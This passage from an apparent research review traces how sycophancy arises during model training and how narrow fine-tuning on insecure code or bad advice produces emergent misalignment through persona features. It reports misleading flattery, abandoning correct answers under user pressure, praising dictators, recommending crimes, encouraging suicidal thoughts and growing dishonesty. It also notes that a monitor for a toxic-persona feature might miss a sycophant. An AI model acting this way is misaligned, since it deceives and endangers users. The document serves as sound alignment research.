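| Correct answers abandoned (SycEval) | 65.9 → 53.4 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.7 |

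All three base models side with the user on about 72% of opinion questions. On the NLP questions that nostalgebraist used, they do so between 67% and 78% of the time, well above the rate for the older OpenAI base models. The gap may come from the methods, since Yang and colleagues judged written replies and nostalgebraist read probabilities, but newer base models may also be more agreeable.

Social sycophancy rises mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The share of advice replies that validate the user increases from 37–47% in the base models to 65–84% after this stage. Human respondents to the same questions validated the user 19% of the time. The base figures are uncertain, however, because they exclude replies that were incoherent or didn't address the user's situation, and only 15–48% of the base models' replies passed this filter. With every reply included, the base models validate the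 user 22–30% of the time, close to the human rate, but incoherent replies lower this figure because they can't validate anyone.

One part of ELEPHANT measures how often a model accepts the premise of a loaded statement. The base models already did so in 77% to 86% of their usable replies, and the finished assistants did so in 84% to 89%. A model has to notice a flaw in a premise before it can challenge it, so a high rate may reflect a failure to notice the flaw as much as sycophancy.

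In SycEval, fine-tuning seems to make models less sycophantic on mathematics questions but more sycophantic on medical ones. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate at which the Tülu model abandoned correct answers fell from 55% to 28% in mathematics and rose from 61% to 80% in medicine. The other two families moved in the same directions, although OLMo's rise in medicine was small. A model that has become good at school mathematics can check a rebuttal against its own working, but it can't easily check a claim about a disease that way.

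Preference training, which is often blamed for sycophancy, had a modest effect in these model families. It raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase came from a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which raised OLMo's opinion agreement from 82% to 94%.

Preference training can still amplify sycophancy already present in the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that such training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward replies. This agrees with the candle-shop calculation. Human raters' taste for flattery also affects their grades, as a later section discusses. Yang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since they tested only three training recipes, and an open recipe for a small model may put far less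 weight on user approval than a commercial one.

### Claims and objections

Yao and colleagues offer a good explanation for much of the conflict between studies. They tested 13 open models from five families on multiple-choice questions, and distinguished deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", from giving up an answer already stated when the user objects.

They also separated how hard a claim pushes a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Firmness is the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's own answer a and the suggested answer x, before anyone suggests anything:

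gap₀ = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x)

The push is how much the suggestion shrinks this gap. The model can switch to x only if the push is at least gap₀.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 75% and a wrong one 15%. The gap between their log-probabilities is log 5, or about 1.6. If the user suggests the wrong answer and this shifts the gap by 2 in its favor, the wrong answer becomes about one and a half times as likely as the right one, so the model switches. A second model that starts at 98% and 1% has a gap of 4.6. After the same shift, the right answer is still about 13 times as likely as the wrong one, so this model looks immune to flattery even though the user's words influenced it just as much.

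Post-training makes models firmer in their answers. In the lineages Yao and colleagues studied, it multiplied the typical lead of the favourite answer over the runner-up by between two and twenty, depending on the lineage and the questions, while accuracy changed much less. A base model can therefore switch answers more often than its fine-tuned version without being more inclined to agree, which may explain some of the fall in the SycEval mathematics scores.

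Every base model showed deference to a claim. On MMLU, a set of exam questions across 57 subjects, the base models already ranked sources much as their descendants did, giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The base model and its released descendant agreed on which source to give more weight in 196 of 200 cases, which covered ten such comparisons for each of five lineages on each of four sets of questions.

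The result was different when the user said the answer didn't seem right but didn't suggest another. The base models mostly kept their original answers. The three that could be scored gave up 20% or less of their correct answers at nearly every level of confidence, and close to none where they were most confident. The released models gave up more than half of their low-confidence correct answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct gave up nearly all of them. In the Tülu lineage, most of this tendency was present after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it.

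The SycEval rebuttals always name an answer, and half of them come before the question, so they test deference to a claim at least as much as resistance to an objection. Yang and colleagues also had to adapt the format for base models, which aren't trained to hold a dialogue, so they added "Revised Answer:" after the user's rebuttal and let the model continue. In ordinary documents a revised answer usually differs from the original, so this wording could lead even a base model imitating a stubborn expert to change its answer.

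### Base models that have already read instructions

A larger study complicates the claim that giving in to objections comes from post-training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved copies of models from 30 lineages. They used short moral accounts, including one by a narrator who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, making it "wrong" in half of the trials and "acceptable" in the other half. They then compared how often the model dropped that verdict after the user objected and after a neutral remark.

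In most lineages, models already yielded to both contrary opinions and bare challenges before post-training. This differs from what Yao and colleagues found, perhaps partly because of the experimental design. A model may be less likely to maintain a verdict supplied to it than an answer it would have chosen, and moral verdicts may be easier to change than factual answers.

The models' training text also matters. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, a contrary opinion raised the chance of dropping the verdict by 24 percentage points. The model then went through mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data before the base model's release. This data included instructions with responses, and within 2,000 steps the effect had risen to 59 points. Yielding to bare challenges rose soon afterwards.

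The OLMo 3 base model that Yang and colleagues tested had already been trained on instruction data. Its scores therefore measure the prior that supervised fine-tuning started from, not a leaning learned only from ordinary human writing. Testing whether human writing alone favours flatterers would require a copy of the model from before the instruction data was added.

Instruction text in the pretraining data can't be the whole explanation. Apertus 8B, a Swiss model whose pretraining data also includes instruction-style text, yielded little until supervised fine-tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first published checkpoint and showed no clear trend afterwards. Huang and Cai caution that data, training objective and length of training change together in these lineages, so their study can show when yielding increases but can't isolate the cause.

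### Where the flattering examples are

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They used 450 opinion questions to find a persona direction for sycophancy in each model, then ran samples from each stage's datasets through the model and recorded how far the activations lay along it.

On this measure, the pretraining text scored lowest in all three families. The supervised fine-tuning data and the preference data scored about the same per example, with small differences in either direction. But supervised fine-tuning used 7 times as many examples as preference training for Tülu 3, 17 times as many for OLMo 3 and 43 times as many for SmolLM3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family also came from the supervised stage. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for the origin of sycophancy in the data they select for the earlier stages as well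 as in raters' preferences.

The measure is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. When the researchers steered each finished assistant along the direction chosen for it, sycophancy in open-ended replies rose by about 26 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and 20 in Tülu 3, but by less than 1 in OLMo 3. The direction also picks up features other than sycophancy. A typical example from OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset is an arithmetic problem about a farmer named Mr. Johnson, and the reply contains no flattery. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring data tends to feature named people and cheerful words such as "glad", while low-scoring data is drier.

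The number of examples is also a rough guide, because neutral examples leave the odds unchanged however many there are. In the preference data, the preferred replies lay further along the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones in all three families. Each preference pair therefore carried some evidence for the sycophant, but how strong that evidence was compared with the evidence in the supervised data can't be judged from the number of examples.

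Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the supervised data came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. If those models flattered because raters had rewarded it, a smaller model that copies their replies learns the raters' preferences indirectly, even though no raters are involved at that stage. As a first check, the researchers scored a collection of preferences over replies written by people on Reddit, and it scored lower than both the supervised and the preference data. This fits the idea that the flattering style comes from other assistants, but one collection from one website isn't enough to confirm it.

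### Copying, ignorance and character

A base model that agrees with a user might be playing a sycophant, or it might be copying an answer letter it has just seen. Yao and colleagues included a control sentence that only mentions that B is one of the listed options. That sentence alone shifted answers toward B by between half as much and as much as a professor's statement that the answer is B. In the base models, the user's own opinion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by only about one unit more than the control sentence did, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

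The shift that remains after subtracting the control could be ordinary use of evidence, since people who offer an answer are often right. But the largest effect came from a user who insisted on an answer, ahead of a professor who specialises in the topic, which fits a wish to please better. If the model used only the likelihood that each person was right, the professor would presumably have more effect. However, a model could also have learned from human dialogue that people tend to give way to someone who insists, without having any particular character.

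Lack of knowledge also produces agreement. SycEval includes trials in which the model starts with a wrong answer and the user offers the right one. The Llama base model adopted the user's answer in 65% of those trials, compared with 59% of trials in which the user was wrong. The finished Tülu 3 assistant did so in 76% and 46%, respectively. The comparison is imperfect because the questions a model first gets wrong tend to be harder. Still, it suggests that the base model follows the user largely regardless of whether he is right, as someone with no idea of the answer would.

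The clearest example of how base models' sycophancy scores can mislead comes from a part of ELEPHANT in which the model must say in one word whether a Reddit poster was at fault. The community had blamed all of these posters. SmolLM3's base model excused them 0.2% of the time and OLMo 3's 99.7% of the time. Neither rate reflects moral judgement or sycophancy, because each model gave almost the same answer whatever the post described.

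Huang and Cai provide a more demanding test of whether a tuned model inherits its sycophantic persona from pretraining. They recorded how much each model yielded on each of 240 moral accounts. The base and released models mostly yielded on different accounts, whereas we might expect roughly the same ones if fine-tuning only raised the probability of a character the base model already played. After allowing for the accounts on which a model wavers without pressure, using the base model's pattern to predict the released model's pattern removed a median of only 3% of the remaining error. Using a copy saved after preference training, late in the released model's development, removed 78% to 97% in the recipes they followed.

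Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant were built on the same Llama base model but responded differently to a user's contrary opinion. In the peanut account, the chance that Hermes 3 would drop its verdict rose from 12% to 94% when the user disagreed. For Meta's assistant, it rose only from 49% to 60%.

This counts against a simple version of the selection account, in which the base model already contains one finished sycophant and training selects it. It counts less against a version in which the base model contains many agreeable characters, each of whom yields on different questions. The base model's pattern would then be an average over all of them, and each recipe could select a different one. Five versions of OLMo 3 were an exception that is at least consistent with this second version. They went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning, and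 for them the base model's pattern removed between 33% and 94% of the remaining error. Supervised fine-tuning thus seems to cause much of the change in the pattern, whether by selecting among characters or by altering them.

### The helpful roles in a base model

Estimating the prior odds also requires evidence about the benevolent persona, and the closest work on that is about helpfulness. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three tuned models to play 275 roles, from editor and consultant to jester and ghost. The models answered 240 questions in these roles, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. For each role, they averaged the models' activations over the replies. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most.

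In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant lay almost at the evaluator end. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the Assistant's average activations and the average over all the roles. Models drifted away from the Assistant end in some conversations, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own workings. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

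One of the three models, Gemma 2 27B, has a public base version. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on it, using the tuned version's replies as input, and found nearly identical main directions. They also found that in base models the axis mainly promotes helpful human roles, such as consultants and coaches, and suppresses spiritual ones. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on human helper roles that the network learned before any post-training.

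The Gemma comparison shows that the base model can tell these characters apart when it reads text written by the tuned model. It doesn't measure how often the base model would write as each character, which is needed to estimate the prior.

The axis also does not separate the sycophant from the sincerely benevolent assistant. Both probably sit towards the helpful end, far from the ghosts and jesters. A consultant, for example, may tell the candle-shop owner that her plan leaves out wages, or may praise the plan because she is paying him. Lu and colleagues found a different direction in Qwen 3 32B that comes closer to measuring care, with caregivers and counsellors at one end and hackers and spies at the other. The default Assistant lay well away from both extremes. Qwen 3 32B is a tuned model, however, and they did not compare it with its base version.

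Other studies of base models only partly cover the sincerely benevolent persona. TruthfulQA tests whether a model gives true answers, but those answers don't risk displeasing anyone. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits through pretraining, but neither honesty nor care was among them. Moving a model away from their sycophantic direction doesn't necessarily make it benevolent, because a rude or careless persona can also disagree with users.

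The same benchmark score is compatible with very different prior odds between the sycophant and the benevolent persona, depending on the benevolent persona's weight. Suppose, for illustration, that a sycophant always takes the user's side on opinion questions and that every other character does so half the time. A base model that agrees 72% of the time would then give the sycophant a weight of 44%. If the benevolent persona had the remaining 56%, the prior odds would favour benevolence by about 1.3 to 1. If it had a weight of 1% and other characters had the rest, the odds would favour the sycophant by 44 to 1.

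To narrow this range, researchers would need prompts that also reveal these other characters. One option is to pair the candle-shop plan with a sound plan from an anxious owner who expects to hear that it will fail. A flatterer who agrees with whatever the user believes would praise the bad plan and condemn the good one. A contrarian would contradict both users and so give the same verdicts as a benevolent adviser. To distinguish those two, the test also needs a sound plan from a confident owner, which the contrarian would attack and the adviser would not. The base model would also have to be able to tell a sound plan from a bad one, because otherwise its replies would show only that it could not judge the plans.

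## Insecure code and the shift of a whole character

The prior odds between two personas help predict an assistant's behaviour only if fine-tuning shifts whole characters rather than single concepts. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with a behaviour very different from flattery, writing insecure code.

### Insecure code and its control

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for ordinary Python code, paired with replies whose code had security holes, such as file permissions that let anyone alter a file. None of the replies mentioned the flaw, as Drake and Eberstadt (2026) explain in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes, a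 clear case of emergent misalignment.

A second model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how benign it was) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish would not count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 that they had registered in advance. The rate also varies widely between models. Drake and Eberstadt put it at about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

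In the most informative control, the replies contained the same flawed code, but the user asked for it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The odds rule may explain why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious programmer hides a security hole in half of his programs and a helpful assistant leaves one by accident in 1%. Flawed code in reply to an ordinary request is then 50 times as likely to come from the malicious programmer as from the assistant, a likelihood ratio of 50 to 1. When the user asks for flawed code for a course, both characters supply it, so the ratio is close to 1. Inoculation prompting (covered in a later section) relies on the same reasoning.

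The odds rule is much less accurate about the size of the effect. Even if each example favoured a malicious character by only 1%, 6,000 of them would multiply his odds by nearly 10^26, leaving the helpful assistant with almost no weight. Yet GPT-4o still gave acceptable or incoherent answers to at least 80% of the questions. A malicious character would also answer many questions innocently, so the share of bad answers understates his weight, but the gap is far too large for this alone to explain. Either the later examples change the odds very little, or the weights depend on the prompt and shifted much further for coding requests than for conversation.

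Nadaf's own experiments also suggest that the teaching control is less reliable on smaller models. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open assistant from Alibaba, training on insecure code produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while training on the teaching version produced 4.5% to 8.0%. Nadaf also made a finer measurement, calculating how far the first training step would push up the probability of harmful answers relative to harmless ones on unrelated prompts. As expected, the insecure version gave a bigger push than the teaching version on 69% of 75 groups of prompts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push the two had in common, and ordinary chat data pushed more strongly towards harmful answers than insecure code did.

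### Traits that come along

Most of the traits that came with insecure code were harmful, so a general concept of harm could explain them. That explanation doesn't fit another experiment, in which Betley and a partly different team fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that the model took on a 19th-century persona, including the belief that it was living in that century.

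The training examples taught only vocabulary, but the model also began to write as if it were in the 19th century, because people who used those names mostly lived when the names were current. Nothing about this shift is harmful or ingratiating. It is what one would expect if the model infers who is writing, as Andreas's toy network did with its three types of author. However, the shift doesn't require a full personality, since "this text dates from the 19th century" could be a single concept with strong links to many habits of speech and belief.

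Psychological tests come closer to measuring a whole character, because psychologists have measured which traits go together in people. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) first studied narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in 318 people, then fine-tuned language models on items from personality questionnaires. Training on as few as 36 items shifted the models across several behavioural measures, in a pattern that closely resembled the human one. But questionnaire items describe the traits directly, so this training was much less narrow than training on a list of bird names.

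### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that code is not essential by fine-tuning the model on incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset produced broad misalignment. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. A version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect can't simply be the loss of that training.

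To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction in the activations, like a persona direction, but nobody chooses beforehand which traits the features track. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations over part of the model's pretraining text and obtained 2.1 million features.

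The researchers ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen. They took 1,000 candidates from the features that rose most, then steered the original model along each one to see whether it became misaligned. They ended with ten features that had strong effects in both directions. Adding any one of them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned version reduced the misalignment. They examined which texts activated the ten features most only after selecting them.

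The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in web text. It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules), especially those that assign the model a persona. Steering GPT-4o along this feature made it answer like a comically evil character, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. An increase in its activation distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. The increase was already noticeable when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model's answers were still harmless.

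The researchers chose these features for how strongly they steer misalignment, so the steering results alone would not be evidence that the features represent a character rather than a concept. The texts that activate the feature are better evidence of a character, because they share a type of speaker. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a bad persona from pretraining because strengthening it makes the bad code or advice more probable.

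Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, for incorrect answers. The model received only a score for each answer, with no villainous text to copy, and it still became broadly misaligned. Before this training, its reasoning often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards it sometimes mentioned another role, such as a "bad boy" persona. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of what produced its answer, but these references are hard to explain if the training only strengthened a concept such as "incorrect".

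The effect is also easy to undo. Retraining the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Since health advice mostly removed the villainous character but left more of the coding habit, the two must be at least partly separate in the network.

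### A subspace that existed beforehand

Wang and colleagues found the important features by comparing models before and after harmful training. Nadaf instead determined the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. The model wrote a reply, and Nadaf ran that reply back through the model twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the reply is identical both times, any difference in its activations comes from the description of the speaker.

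Nadaf did this in four subject areas and kept the four main directions of difference in each. These directions span a subspace, which contains all their combinations. The subspaces for different areas overlapped by 51% on average, whereas random ones would overlap by less than 0.1%. Most of what they shared lay outside a subspace Nadaf built the same way for writing style.

If fine-tuning works through this subspace, removing it should prevent the misalignment. Nadaf deleted the part of the activations that lies in the subspace at every step of training on harmful data, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Deleting a random subspace of the same size left the share at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers while the text stayed coherent.

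This is strong evidence that harmful training uses something the model already had. It is less clear what the subspace represents. The model also failed to learn the harmful behaviour it was being trained on when the subspace was deleted, so the deletion may have removed the ability to portray any bad character. It could equally have removed a plain concept of recklessness, since Nadaf defined the directions by contrasting reckless with careful speakers. Deleting the subspace after training removed only about a third of the misalignment.

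Nadaf worked with a finished assistant, so the experiment can't show that pretraining created the subspace, but other evidence makes this plausible. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found an "evil" direction very early in the pretraining of OLMo. Drake and Eberstadt report that the misalignment direction they studied in Qwen2.5 was already readable before post-training, with a classifier score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They don't attribute it to human writing, because recent pretraining text may include output from earlier assistants.

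### Villains in human writing and in synthetic dialogues

If the misaligned persona comes from human writing, that writing alone might bring it out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They repeated the feature search on four open models and found similar features, including one in Gemma 3 27B that raised misalignment to 62% when they steered the model along it. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated these features. Many portrayed villains, domination or coercion, while others had no common subject but shared a mocking tone.

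The researchers turned 1,000 of the documents chosen for a feature into training dialogues. A language model wrote a user prompt to suit each document, and the document's human-written text, cleaned of web clutter, became the assistant's reply. For comparison, a language model wrote both a new prompt and a new reply from each document's content. For a second comparison, it did the same with randomly chosen documents. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after training at the same learning rate.

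| Replies in the training dialogues | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human text from the selected documents | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic replies based on the selected documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic replies based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human text also made the models much less coherent. In Gemma 3, 32% of answers were incoherent, compared with about 10% after training on the synthetic replies. The highest rate in the table, 10.4%, is 25 answers out of 240, so the exact figures are uncertain. But Vetter and colleagues found a statistically reliable difference between selected and random documents across models and learning rates.

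This counts against the persona account only if text full of villains is good evidence that the Assistant is a villain. A fan's page about a villain is evidence that its writer is a fan, and even a villain's own speech, pasted into a reply, may look like an odd document rather than the Assistant's answer. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that synthetic dialogues do this efficiently. They leave open whether the dialogue format or the phrasing typical of language models matters more. Testing replies written by people to the same prompts would help separate the two.

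### The effect of the fine-tuning method

In the experiments so far, the training data determined the outcome. Drake and Eberstadt kept the data and starting model the same and changed the training method. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes those parameters and trains a small number of new ones. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

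LoRA adapters with less capacity produced more misalignment, at a rate of 10.4% at rank 1 compared with 1.3% at rank 64. LoRA also moved the model's activations towards the misalignment direction, whereas full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it. Drake and Eberstadt think that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the specific programming flaws, so the easiest way to make them more probable is to shift towards a persona that would write them. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the coding habit without shifting the persona.

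Full fine-tuning doesn't always keep misalignment from spreading beyond the training task. When the same family of models was trained on openly harmful medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned, and Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning on GPT-4o throughout. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the network represents harmful medical advice as closer to the misaligned persona than insecure code is, so even a method with plenty of capacity learns the advice by adopting the persona. In the smaller Qwen2.5 models, insecure code had little effect at any rank. The contrast may therefore be specific to one model and one dataset.

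This is still awkward for the odds rule, which includes the prior and the evidence but not the number of adjustable parameters. Under the rule, two training runs with the same prior and evidence should end with the same character. They may not if a network fits its examples by selecting a character only when that is easier than learning the behaviour directly. The theorem on penalised reinforcement learning left the same gap.

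Drake and Eberstadt's measurements rule out one simple explanation, that fine-tuning causes misalignment by undoing the assistant training and returning the model to its base state. All four tuned models, trained on secure or insecure code by either method, drifted back towards the base model by about the same amount, but only the one trained with LoRA on insecure code moved towards the misalignment direction. The drift towards the base model was almost at right angles to that direction.

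### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. They had four models, including GPT-4o, play 100 characters, one of them a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character rated 30 statements about morality ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. Costa and Vicente compared every original model with a version trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code.

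The characters became cruder after the harmful training. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The characters became less consistent too. Across the 3,000 pairs of character and statement, GPT-4o's ten ratings spanned at least four points in 109 cases after insecure code, in 2 after secure code and in none before fine-tuning. The models mostly kept their general ability. None of the four lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a broad exam, and GPT-4o made no errors on a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

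To look for the damage inside a model, Costa and Vicente recorded the activations of Qwen3-235B for 1,000 character descriptions and asked how many directions the differences between them occupied. They used the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one independent direction. If ten directions carry equal variance, the ratio is 10, and if one direction carries all of it, the ratio is 1. Shifting every character equally towards villainy would leave the ratio unchanged. At the final layer it fell by 10.5% after insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the gap was only half a point, and each version came from a single training run.

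Repeatability fell by an average of 60% after training on secure code and 75% after training on insecure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning itself. Collapse is therefore a doubtful explanation for misaligned answers that appear only after harmful training.

Costa and Vicente have a better argument that the models didn't simply switch to a villain. When they asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models rated care and fairness lower. Most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated both highly. Deception doesn't easily explain those high ratings, because the models could equally have posed as decent when asked about ruling the world, and they often didn't.

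The quick recovery that Wang and colleagues observed counts against collapse as the main cause. If training had erased the distinctions between characters, 120 examples of sound code would be unlikely to restore them. Collapse and a shift in the Assistant's character could still happen together, as Costa and Vicente accept. They propose training a model on harmful data while keeping its role-play answers close to the original ones. If the model still became misaligned, that would mean the Assistant can take on a worse character without the other characters degrading.

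### A single harmful direction

A simpler rival explanation is that the network might have one direction for "harmful" or "what one shouldn't do", rather than a set of characters, and that training on bad code might push it along that direction because a general change is easier to learn than a specific one. Drake and Eberstadt cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that broad misalignment can fit the training data better than a narrow version. Nadaf's results partly support this. Three models trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports moved in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

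Findings about which traits appear together distinguish a harmful direction from a malicious character. The teaching control does not distinguish them, because a course on security removes both the harm and the malice. Nadaf's deletion experiment does not distinguish them either.

Wang and colleagues found that the mixture of bad behaviours depended on the training data, whereas a single harmful direction should only produce more or less of one thing. Models trained on code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Steering along the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not make it less accurate, while steering along a feature for satire did lower its accuracy. Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 2 along three different features and got a megalomaniac, a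 stern moralist on gender and a political agitator from the same prompt. The bird names are further evidence, since a harmful direction would not explain why a model answers as if it were another century.

These results suggest several bundles of traits rather than a single axis of harm. The traits in each bundle are more loosely connected than those of a character in a novel, which fits best with the intermediate possibility of linked concepts. Costa and Vicente report that Li and colleagues (2026) could predict harmful answers from a prompt's distance from the centre of the training data. Models prompted to play an evil persona showed a different pattern. This counts against a single switch that changes the speaker in every conversation, although a mixture whose persona weights vary with the prompt might produce a similar result.

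### Consequences for the sycophant

Training on insecure code can bring in traits with no practical connection to code, so training on flattery could plausibly bring in traits unconnected with approval. For example, the candle-shop owner's flatterer might also hide his own mistakes. These experiments provide little evidence about how probable such a flatterer was to begin with. A hidden security hole mainly favours a third character over both the sycophant and the sincerely benevolent assistant, and it is poor evidence for choosing between those two. The benevolent persona would avoid it for the user's sake, and the sycophant would avoid it if he expected the user to find out.

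That third character is also easier to notice. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful training weakened features linked to the assistant's identity, to refusals and to empathy. A sycophant would presumably keep all of these features, except perhaps some of those linked to refusals, because he still plays a helpful assistant and sounds more sympathetic than most. A monitor for the toxic persona feature could miss him completely.

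It is also hard to predict which other traits narrow training will change. Ye and colleagues used automated searches to build thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected side effects. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of them predicted a side effect correctly 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The datasets were partly selected to be surprising, so the effects of typical training data may be easier to predict. But Ye and colleagues also cite a case that nobody designed, in which a dataset on business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. OpenAI later studied whether good traits spread from narrow training in the same way.

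Researchers could study flattery with the design used in the work on insecure code. They would train one model to praise weak business plans when the owner wants an honest opinion, and another to give the same praise when the owner asks for a sample of empty flattery to show a class. They would then give both models tasks where nobody's approval is at stake, such as reporting an error in a log. If only the first model began to hide its errors, the cause would be what the praise implied about the Assistant, since both models learned the same replies. Running the study with both LoRA and full fine-tuning would show whether the result depended on the training method.

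## Models fine-tuned to flatter or agree

If fine-tuning selects whole characters, a model trained on a little flattery should also pick up the flatterer's other traits. Several teams have trained models to flatter, agree or sound warm, then measured what else changed. The trained behaviour usually spread well beyond the subjects used in training. It is less clear whether the models took on a whole character or only a few related habits.

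### The sycophancy direction and flawed arithmetic

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated the search for persona directions in chat models. A researcher supplies a trait's name and a plain-language description. The pipeline generates contrasting prompts and takes the difference in average activations, much as Moskvoretskii and colleagues later did for base models. Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy (which they define as insincere flattery) and hallucination (inventing facts) in two small open assistants, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

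Adding the sycophancy direction made the models fawn over the user. The direction also activated before a model began to reply, so it could help predict whether the model would flatter the user.

The researchers then built training sets meant to produce each of the three traits, and others that contained only mistakes. Training on one of the latter, a set of math problems with wrong answers, increased all three traits. The rise in sycophancy is hard to explain if the training strengthened only a concept of approval, because people don't want wrong answers to math problems. A bad character might well both get math wrong and flatter people, but a general direction for "bad assistant" would also explain the result.

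A second experiment suggests how such training works. While fine-tuning models on the harmful sets, the researchers added the direction for the unwanted trait to the models' activations. The models largely kept their good behaviour and lost little or no accuracy on the MMLU exam questions. This makes sense if training normally fits flattering replies by shifting the model along the sycophancy direction. When the researchers add that shift themselves, the model's parameters need to change less to fit the replies.

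### From sore ankles to car repairs

A larger experiment tested whether flattery learned in one subject spreads to others. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 answer 6,000 questions in each of three subjects: health, careers and car maintenance. It answered every question as an evil assistant, as a sycophantic one and as one that makes things up. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on one character's answers in one subject, then tested them on the other subjects.

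Another model judged how strongly each reply showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each rating s by the probability p(s) that the judge gave it:

score = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s)

The sycophantic models flattered users in all three subjects, whichever one they had trained on. In both model families, they scored substantially higher than the evil models. This may be because the flatterer was the more probable character before fine-tuning.

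Much of this flattery was compatible with sound advice. In one training example, a user asks about an ankle that hurts after cold showers. The sycophantic reply calls the user's "diagnostic intuition" second to none, but also correctly explains that cold narrows blood vessels and recommends seeing a doctor.

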